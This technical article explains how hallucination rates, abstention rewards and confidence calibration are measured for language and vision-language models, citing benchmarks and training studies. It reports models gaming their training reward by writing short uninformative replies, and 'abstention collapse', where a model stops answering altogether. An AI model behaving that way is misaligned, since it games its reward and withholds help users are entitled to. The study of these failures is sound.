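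In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that removed questions that had become too easy. Its net score (the new name for the index) was 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22 percent. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32 percent it did not get right, was 22 ÷ 32, or about 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those two figures imply that it was right on about 59 percent of the questions and wrong on about 5 percent.

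The table shows the same wrong answers as a share of three different totals. The middle row leaves out partially correct answers.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 5% |
| Questions attempted | 24% | 7% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

All three are called "hallucination rate" somewhere in the literature. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, leaves abstentions out of the denominator for one of its two rates, as in the middle row. Even specialist writers confuse them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, defines Artificial Analysis's rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures cannot both be shares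 of total answers, because they add up to more than 100 percent. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it was wrong on about 40 percent of all questions.

The choice of denominator also makes the rate a poor way to compare models with different accuracy. When the test launched, GPT-5 at its high setting had 39 percent accuracy and a rate of 81 percent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16 percent accuracy and a rate of 26 percent. Despite the gap in rates, the answers they gave were about equally reliable. GPT-5 gave about 39 right answers for every 49 wrong ones, and Haiku about 16 for every 22, so a little over 40 percent of each model's answers were right, again leaving out partially correct ones. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined more often. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1 percent, belonged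 to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, according to Artificial Analysis.

The hallucination rate can even get worse when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, or from 69 to 71 percent, with no new errors. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of Artificial Analysis's widely read Intelligence Index, and the non-hallucination rate another 5 percent. The extra right answers would therefore add about 0.1 point to the index through accuracy and subtract about 0.1 point through the non-hallucination rate. Still, by including the non-hallucination rate, at least one main scoreboard now gives some credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues had urged.

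### Training with a reward for abstaining

If scoring rules affect how a model behaves, a model trained under a different rule should behave differently. Several groups have tested this with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces many replies, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which gives a reply 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the reply and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a right answer. The threshold defined above is therefore 100 percent, and answering can never earn more than abstaining.

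What keeps the model answering is a second part of the formula, called the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those it had before training. The cheapest way to earn more is then to keep the right answers and turn wrong ones into abstentions. The researchers trained on questions from real conversations with chatbots and tested the result on separate benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, the multiple-choice science exam:

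| Measure | PopQA, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 71%, 27% | 50%, 28% |
| Right, out of questions attempted | 22%, 40% | 49%, 61% |
| Right, when told to guess | 20%, 21% | 48%, 49% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others, because it shows that the trained model could still give the right answers when told to guess. It had therefore become more selective without forgetting facts. Some of the new abstentions replaced right answers, so accuracy with abstention allowed fell by up to 15 percent of its earlier value. In written biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30 to 14, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. When the researchers set the KL penalty too low, the model learned to avoid contradiction by writing very short, uninformative replies.

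Chen and colleagues used one reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied it between runs, which comes close to training the same model under different grading rules. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention *r*, which was fixed within each run. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when *p* is above (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. The table shows results for two small models on questions from medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

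| Reward *r* | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

In the first row, the threshold equals the chance of a blind guess among four options being right, so abstaining never scores better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, which is direct evidence that the scoring rule changes behavior. The reward can also easily make a model abstain too much. At a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. That was probably a mistake even under this scoring rule, since about 70 percent of the few answers it gave at *r* = 0 were right, above the 65 percent threshold. *KARL* (2026) reports the same problem with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and calls it "abstention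 collapse".

Granite failed in the opposite way on open-ended mathematics problems. It almost never abstained on these before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and with *r* = −0.25 it still never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first on exam questions, with a random 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, its wrong answers on the mathematics problems fell from 54 to 26 percent, and its right answers from 46 to 35 percent. The researchers tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in these results mean little, but the swings from no abstention to complete abstention are far too large to be due to chance.

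### Which penalty to use

Critics can object that any particular penalty is arbitrary. OpenAI's published principles for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they assign no scores. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from a wrong answer depends on the situation. Overstating an elevator's weight limit is worse than making up the meaning of an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student study. They consider the 50 percent threshold implied by *L* = 1 better than none, but not right for every use.

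For a specific use, a tester can estimate the penalty from the consequences. Suppose a customer asks a model when a shop closes. If the model abstains, the customer phones the shop, which takes 5 minutes. A right answer saves those 5 minutes. A wrong answer also saves them, but it sends the customer on a wasted 50-minute trip, for a net loss of 45 minutes. The penalty is then 45 ÷ 5 = 9, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

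People use a general leaderboard for different purposes, so it is better to report scores at several penalties for wrong answers, or the penalty at which two models swap ranks. That penalty is the difference in their shares of right answers divided by the difference in their shares of wrong answers. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon it is about 0.5, so Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini is better otherwise. Readers can compare that number with the ratio of harm to benefit in their own use. This works only if the leaderboard publishes the shares of right and wrong answers.

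The problem is harder in training, where a fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that, of two earlier methods, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1 and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Its method aims to make the threshold adjustable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search the web, sets a different reward for each question. The researchers first estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, then make the basic reward for abstaining 1 minus that estimate, after scaling it by a factor they call "courage". Without the scaling, abstaining earns 0.8 on a question the model would get right 20 percent of the time, and 0.1 on one it would get right 90 percent of the time. Setting rewards by question may help in training, but it would not work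 for a leaderboard, because two models could earn different marks for the same reply to the same question.

### Whether to state the rule

Real users almost never announce a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. A model might abstain when unsure only if the prompt mentions points, and still guess when a customer asks when the shop closes. Grok 4 scored 0.02 at *L* = 1 without the rule and 0.22 with it, which shows how much stating the rule can change a model's behavior.

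A tester can measure both scores with little extra work. The model doesn't see the penalty when it answers the plain questions, so the tester can collect those replies once and rescore them at each value of *L* (see *Reproducing the experiments*). The plain score is the better guide to everyday use. The stated-rule score shows whether the model can adjust when someone specifies the stakes, as a company might in the instructions for its chatbot. Leaving the rule out could also test whether a model recognizes by itself that elevator limits call for more care than acronyms, but the tester would then have to put a number on each harm.

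### Grading a hedge

A penalty still leaves only three outcomes: right, wrong and abstaining. As under binary grading, a hedge does not change the mark, and Kalai and colleagues describe the three-way split as a deliberate simplification. One attempt to do better is the Distributional Correctness Score, which Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes for multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know". It uses the probability that the model gives to every option:

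score = (probability of the right answer − total probability of the wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in wrong answers, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Complete confidence in "I don't know" scores 0. A tester can multiply the wrong-answer term by a penalty, *L*, which gives the same threshold as before, *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

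Burns compares two models that each give the right answer a probability of 40 percent. Applied to the shop door, where the right answer is 4 pm, his numbers look like this:

| Model | 3 pm | 4 pm | 5 pm | 6 pm | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31% | 40% | 27% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Second | 15% | 40% | 5% | 1% | 39% | 0.12 |

Both models assign the highest probability to 4 pm, so both get full marks for accuracy. The first puts most of its remaining probability on closing times that would mislead a customer, while the second puts most of it on abstaining.

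Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks to this score and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model's highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, where its accuracy was 68 percent. A model can score this low without firmly believing anything false. If it spreads its probability evenly over four options, it scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. To score near zero, it has to put that probability on "I don't know" instead, which models may seldom do unless trained or told to.

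The method needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities, so it cannot grade the word "probably" in a free-text reply. It also does not reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose the evidence makes 4 pm 60 percent likely and 5 pm 40 percent likely. A model that reports exactly those probabilities has an expected score of 0.04, while one that puts all its probability on 4 pm has an expected score of 0.20. If no answer is more than 50 percent likely, putting all the probability on "I don't know" maximizes the expected score. Burns designed the score to reward trustworthy behavior and leaves the accuracy of the percentages to other measures. The score can therefore distinguish between hedges that models already make, but a model trained to maximize it would learn to stop hedging.

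## Measuring how confident a model is

A score with an error penalty does not measure the model's confidence in each answer. A model with a negative score may have had inaccurate confidence estimates, or it may have answered even when its confidence was accurately low. Recording a confidence figure with every answer helps testers distinguish these cases and lets them apply any threshold without asking the questions again.

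### Ways to get a figure

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This requires only the model's text output, so it works with any chatbot, but the number may not match the probabilities inside the network. In *Grounded or Guessing*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) had five open vision-language models rate their own answers. Nearly all the ratings were above 80 percent, whether or not the answers were right. The wording of the request also matters. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models often gave inflated figures when asked about their own confidence, so the researchers instead asked how certain one could be about "the model's answer".

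Testers can also read the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, if the company that runs the model makes them available. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen option's label by the total for all the labels. If A has a probability of 0.40 and B, C and D have a combined 0.20, the confidence in A is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 67 percent. Confidence is harder to measure in free-text answers because the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "4 pm", "16:00" and "four o'clock", so a low probability may reflect only the choice of wording.

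The probability a model assigns to an answer may differ from the chance that the answer is right. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* (2026) tested models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training, whose scoring makes it worthwhile to give an answer with at least a 25 percent chance of being right. With four options, the largest probability can never be below 25 percent, so a model that relied on it would never leave a blank. To estimate the chance of being right, the researchers instead took the model's answers on seven other exams, sorted them by confidence into ten equal groups, and used the share of right answers in the group that matched the new answer's confidence.

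Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten replies are "4 pm", the confidence is 70 percent. This needs only the model's text output, but it is slow. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) timed semantic entropy, a version that groups replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. It took 7 seconds per question on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, compared with 0.6 seconds for a stated confidence number. The method also fails when a model repeats the same mistake, for example, if it always misreads a 4 on a sign as a 9.

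The tester can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This method, often called P(True), needs access to token probabilities. In the experiment by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, most P(True) scores were below 20 or above 80 percent, and the scores in neither group matched the share of answers that were correct. A model that could not read the sign when it answered may be no better at reading it when it checks the answer.

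Finally, a tester can train a probe, a small program that predicts whether the model's answer will be right from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the image and question. This requires access to the model's internals and a large set of answers already marked right or wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 20,000. A probe may work less well on questions unlike those it learned from.

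### Scoring the figures

Testers then need to check the confidence figures against the results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A wrong answer at 90 percent confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and one at 60 percent adds 0.36. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. A model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, which isn't true under the Distributional Correctness Score.

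Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester groups answers by confidence, often into ten ranges of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The choice of groups affects the result, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group can cancel out.

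AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

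Suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0 |

Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 24 = 0.5, which means this model's confidence is no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though an ECE of 0.15 may look tolerable.

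The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.285. If the model had given 60 percent confidence every time, its Brier score would have improved to 0.24 and its ECE to zero, but its AUROC would still have been 0.5. Conversely, a model that gave 99 percent to the six right answers and 95 percent to the four wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC but an ECE of about 0.37.

A tester with enough graded answers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the model's confidence scores. Poor separation between right and wrong answers is harder to fix, because rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot change the AUROC. Separation therefore matters more for deciding when a model should abstain, but calibration matters when a person will read the score and act on it.

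A risk-coverage curve shows how often the model would be wrong if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If confidence is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks. In the ten-answer example, risk is 40 percent whether the model answers all ten questions or only the five where its confidence was 90 percent.

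Dang and colleagues drew these curves for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using its stated confidence. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, risk stayed below 10 percent even at full coverage. But on MMMU-Pro, a much harder college-level test, about 67 percent of all its answers were wrong, compared with about 81 percent of its most confident ones.

### How the methods compare

Dang and colleagues also measured how far token probabilities and stated confidence disagree. They tested seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images and took both measures of confidence from the same replies. The table shows some of the largest differences, with ECE first and AUROC second in each cell.

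| Model | Test | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMBench | 0.08, 0.91 | 0.06, 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMStar | 0.44, 0.66 | 0.19, 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConBench | 0.09, 0.86 | 0.39, 0.36 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | ScienceQA | 0.02, 0.99 | 0.15, 0.53 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | MMMU-Pro | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.78 |

On the three general tests (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for all seven models. On MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better for several of the open models, including InternVL2.5-4B. Better separation did not always mean better calibration. On MMStar, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence separated the answers slightly less well than its token probabilities but was much better calibrated. A tester therefore can't assume that one method will suit every model and test.

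Some of the extreme values may come from how the researchers processed the replies. When a reply gave no confidence figure, they recorded 50 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.38 on MMBench, and most of that error must come from figures that were too low, possibly including those recorded as 50, although the researchers call the model severely overconfident. Their other results imply that it answered about 88 percent of the questions correctly, so even claiming 100 percent every time would have given an ECE of only 0.12. GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.55 on AI2D, a test about diagrams, but the published figures imply an accuracy of about 21 percent, when small open models reached about 80. A fault in matching its answers to the options seems more likely than truly poor performance. Testers should report how many confidence figures are missing and check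 that each model's accuracy is plausible before interpreting its calibration.

Dang and colleagues then trained a simple formula to combine the two figures. On MMMU-Pro, the combined figure had an ECE of 0.02 for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 0.51 for token probabilities and 0.42 for stated confidence. But its AUROC was 0.60, lower than the 0.70 for stated confidence alone, which a reader who saw only the calibration result would miss.

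Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared other methods on about 30,500 questions, including general, medical and financial ones. The table gives averages for five open models, among them Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B.

| Method | Access needed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is true | Token probabilities | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Asking for a number | Text | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Probe | Activations and marked answers | 0.09 | 0.77 |

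The probe had an advantage because, unlike the other two methods, it was trained on marked answers, and 41 percent of the test questions came from the same collection as its training questions. Not all methods that use activations work well. One such method, CCPS, trains a classifier on how a model's internal state responds to small disturbances. It had an AUROC of 0.73 on LLaVA-NeXT-13B but only 0.45 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

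Results for agreement among repeated answers are just as uneven. Park and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on all four of their tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did worse on three of the four, despite taking several times as long.

### Combining accuracy and confidence in one score

Accuracy ignores confidence, and a model can have a low ECE while answering most questions wrongly. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes confidence-weighted accuracy, which combines accuracy and calibration in one score. The paper also introduces the CertainlyUncertain test, which pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, some made by removing the relevant object from a photograph. A right answer adds the model's confidence to the score and a wrong answer subtracts it, so an answer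 given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.9 or −0.9. A partly right answer earns half as much as a right one. The confidence figure comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. "I don't know" counts as right if the question is unanswerable and wrong if it is answerable, so a confident but unnecessary abstention is penalized as much as a confident error.

The measure can change the ranking of models. Qwen-VL-Chat was more accurate than LLaVA-1.6-7B (64 percent against 54 percent) but had a lower weighted score (0.13 against 0.20). Chandu and colleagues take the large gap between accuracy and weighted scores as a sign of poor calibration, but much of that gap would appear even with perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 64 percent of the time and always gave its confidence as 64 percent would score 0.64 × (0.64 − 0.36), or about 0.18. Qwen-VL-Chat's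 ECE of 0.79 on unanswerable questions is better evidence of poor calibration. After training on CertainlyUncertain's own examples, its ECE was 0.31 and its weighted score was 0.49.

A more basic weakness of confidence-weighted accuracy is that it rewards a model for misstating its confidence. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected score is *c*(2*p* − 1). The model therefore maximizes its expected score by claiming 100 percent confidence when *p* is above 50 percent and zero when *p* is below it. In the example of ten answers, claiming 100 percent every time would have raised the weighted score from 0.15 to 0.20 but worsened the ECE from 0.15 to 0.40. The measure may still be useful for comparing models that have not adapted to it, but it is a poor training target if the goal is honest percentages.

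*VB* (2026), which tests whether models can judge what is visible in a photograph, uses a different rule. A right answer scores the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores 0.25. The rule is meant to stop models from gaining points for wrong answers given with low confidence, which some scoring rules allow. But because a wrong answer scores 0 at any confidence, a model again does best by always stating 100 percent confidence when it answers. The Brier score avoids this problem, though it has no separate score for abstentions.

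### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed RadLE, a test of radiological diagnosis. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) presented the first version in September 2025, comparing the accuracy of AI models and human experts on 50 difficult cases. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy of 83 percent for radiologists, 51 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 percent for trainees.

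RadLE 2.0 (2026) scores confidence as well as correctness. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns 0. Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Errors subtract points, so the radiologists' score does not mean that they got half the cases right.

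Different models came first on different measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 led when the scoring took confidence into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third index, which measures how well a model recognizes cases it should pass to a human. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The research team thinks several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

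RadLE 2.0's scoring has the same weakness as confidence-weighted accuracy if the deduction for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one at every level of confidence. A model with a 55 percent chance of being right would then score best by claiming maximum confidence instead of choosing a middle rating. RadLE 2.0 can still show which models make many confident errors, but its points don't directly measure whether answers rated 3 are correct more often than answers rated 2.

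### Confidence that does not come from the picture

A vision-language model can be confident because the image supports its answer, or because its training text makes that answer likely. Suppose most shops in the training text close at 5 pm on Sundays, but the sign in the photograph gives 4 pm. The model may answer "5 pm" with high confidence, and do so every time it is asked. Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers would then both make the wrong answer look reliable.

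Park and colleagues showed this with ViLP, a test that pairs the same question with images that agree with common knowledge and images that contradict it. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC of entropy was 0.83 on the images that agreed with common knowledge but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on those that contradicted it. Stated confidence, semantic entropy and a measure based on internal activations also did substantially worse on the contradictory images.

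Their method, VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification), tests how much the model's certainty depends on the image:

1. The model answers the question, and a program calculates the average entropy over the tokens of the answer.
2. The program uses the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each part of the image influenced the processing of the answer, to find the most important regions.
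3. It hides those regions from the model and calculates the entropy of the answer again.
4. The increase in entropy is the image-information score. VAUQ multiplies this by a weight, α, and subtracts the result from the original entropy.

A high final score indicates a likely hallucination. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.2. Hiding the important regions raises the first answer's entropy to 0.9 and the second's to only 0.25. With α set to 1, the first scores 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The second answer is more suspect because the model was almost as certain with those regions hidden.

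On the images that contradicted common knowledge, VAUQ raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 0.48 to 0.70, and barely changed it on the other images. It took 0.73 seconds per question, about a tenth of the time semantic entropy took. On the whole ViLP test, VAUQ's AUROC was 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only about 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, and a slower method did slightly better on InternVL3.5-8B. VAUQ needs no training, but a tester needs access to the model's attention weights and must choose both α and how much of the image to hide.

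Khanmohammadi and colleagues address the same problem with a probe. An ordinary probe learns only from activations that the model produced with the image present, so it has no examples of what they look like without visual evidence. Blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR) supplies them. For every training question, the researchers run the model once with the real image and once with a black rectangle of the same size, and record its activations just before it begins to answer. The probe learns to predict whether the answer to the real image is right. For right answers, training also adds a cost of

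max(0, γ − (*c*<sub>real</sub> − *c*<sub>black</sub>)),

where *c*<sub>real</sub> and *c*<sub>black</sub> are the probe's confidence with each image and γ is the gap that the researchers want between them. If γ is 0.2 and the probe gives 0.80 with the real image and 0.75 with the black one, the cost is 0.15. Once training is finished, the probe needs only the real image, so the method adds no time in use. It can even flag a question before the model has written an answer.

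Averaged over the five models, BICR had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.09 and 0.77 for an otherwise similar probe trained without black images. Removing the added loss term from BICR lowered its AUROC by about 0.03. BICR's improvement over the other probe is modest, and most of its advantage over asking the model how confident it is comes from using a trained probe.

BICR also needs access to activations, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. Khanmohammadi and colleagues caution that a difference in activations between the real and black images is only indirect evidence that the model used the picture. The activations change whenever the image does, even if the model attends to the wrong part of it. The added penalty also applies to every right answer, including those the model could have given from text alone. BICR's output is therefore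 better read as an estimate of whether an answer is right than as proof that it came from the image.

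## Writing questions that have no correct answer

VAUQ and BICR use a model's internals to estimate whether its answer came from the picture. A tester without access to those internals can instead ask questions for which the picture supports no answer. If the model is still confident in an answer, that confidence must come from something other than the picture.

### What an unanswerable item measures

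A model may answer an ordinary question correctly because it read the picture well, remembered a fact from training or guessed luckily. If a tester masks the Sunday line of a shop sign and asks, "According to this sign, when does it close on Sunday?", the reference answer is that the sign does not show it. Knowing the shop's hours or guessing them correctly therefore does not help the model. The tester can still observe whether the model commits to a time, and how firmly. That firmness is the model's decision confidence, which exists even when no answer could be right.

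The scoring also becomes simpler. Every closing time counts as wrong here, so an answer's Brier score is just its confidence squared, *c*². A "5 pm" at 90 percent confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, and one at 30 percent gets 0.09. Expected calibration error equals the model's average confidence, because the share of right answers is zero in every confidence bin. AUROC is undefined, since there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

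An average of *c*² combines how often a model answers with how confident it is when it does. If an abstention counts as zero confidence, a model that names a closing time on half the items at 90 percent confidence averages 0.405, almost the same as the 0.41 for a model that names one on every item at 64 percent confidence. It is better to report the share of items answered and the average confidence of those answers separately.

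There is a trap in the word "confidence". A model may reply, "The sign does not show the Sunday hours," and add that it is 95 percent sure. It is right, and rightly confident, but a script that squares the figure will record a cost of 0.90, more than for the "5 pm" at 90 percent. The tester has to say what the confidence is about, and there are two workable requests:

- "How likely is it that the closing time you gave is the one on the sign?" A reply that gives no time counts as 0.
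- "How likely is it that this sign shows the Sunday closing time?" The right value is 1 for the intact photograph and 0 for the masked one.

The question about what the sign shows gives a number even when the model abstains, and it makes AUROC usable again across both photographs. But the question also hints that the evidence may be missing, so the tester should ask it in a separate conversation from the ordinary question.

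Neither figure shows everything the model has computed. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* reports that models tested on TRAPSBench, which uses synthetic physics videos, encoded the need to abstain without expressing it.

### Kinds of unanswerable item

The table combines the categories of three tests of vision-language models (MM-SAP, MM-UPD and MoHoBench) and applies them to the shop door.

| Kind | Example | Best reply | Answerable twin |
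|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | "When does it close on Sunday?", with the Sunday line masked | "Something covers the Sunday line." | The intact photo |
| False premise | "What color is the dog in the doorway?", with no dog there | "There is no dog in the doorway." | A photo with a dog in the doorway |
| No valid option | The intact photo, with the options 2, 3, 5 and 6 pm and "none of the above" | "None of the above." | The same options with 4 pm in place of 5 pm |
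| Several defensible answers | "What color is the sign?", with a red sign and a blue one | Ask which sign, or describe both | A photo with one sign |
| Facts no image could show | "Why does the owner close early on Sundays?" | "The photo does not show the reason." | None with the same question |

The last kind is the hardest to control, because no photograph makes the question answerable. The tester has to compare it with a different question, such as one about the color of the door, and a model could then tell the two apart by their wording. Questions with several defensible answers have another weakness, because a model that mentions only the red sign has still said something true. That answer is a fault only if the user needed to know about the other sign.

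### Correcting, rejecting and abstaining

The best replies in the table require different skills. To say that there is no dog, a model must see the doorway clearly enough to rule one out. If the photograph were too dark to show the doorway, the same reply would have no basis. To choose "none of the above" for the intact sign, the model must read the closing time and compare it with each option. It can be completely sure that the shop closes at 4 pm, so "I can't tell" would be a mistake. For the masked sign, the model should abstain, because "none of the above" would be an unfounded claim that the shop closes at none of the listed times.

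In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered an existing multiple-choice test to build MM-UPD, which tests some of these skills separately. They made 820 items by deleting the right option, 919 by swapping in the options of an unrelated question, and 356 by swapping in an unrelated image. When the right option is missing, a model earns the point by choosing "none of the above", by declining, or by stating the deleted answer anyway. Their main measure, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model solves the original item and rejects the altered one.

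Adding a "none of the above" option can help one model and hurt another. When the correct option was deleted, this addition raised the dual accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.6 to 38.8 percent but lowered that of the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B from 53.2 to 29.9 percent.

A later experiment on MM-UPD gives some evidence that the skills have different causes inside a model. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of remedy on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a small open model. One rejected answers whose confidence fell below a threshold. The other, called steering, changed the model's activations while it processed the question, strengthening patterns that accompany correct abstention and weakening those that accompany correct answers. The table gives dual accuracy, using the best of six confidence measures for each kind of item.

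| Remedy | Right option deleted | Unrelated options | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Confidence threshold | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The threshold added about 17 points when the right option was missing and almost none when the image was unrelated. Steering did better than the threshold only with unrelated images. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that when the right option is deleted, the image and question still fit together, so the model has to check the options instead of noticing a mismatch. These results come from one small model, but they justify reporting a separate score for each kind of item.

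### HumbleBench

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents HumbleBench, a test that focuses on "none of the above". It has 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Each question has five options, and the last, "none of the above", is correct for 14.6 percent of the questions.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 candidate questions from human labels and short machine-written descriptions of 4,500 photographs. Four team members checked every candidate against its photograph, deleted 45 percent and corrected the answer to another 11 percent. Many of the deleted questions, such as one about the color of a silver and white laptop, had more than one defensible answer.

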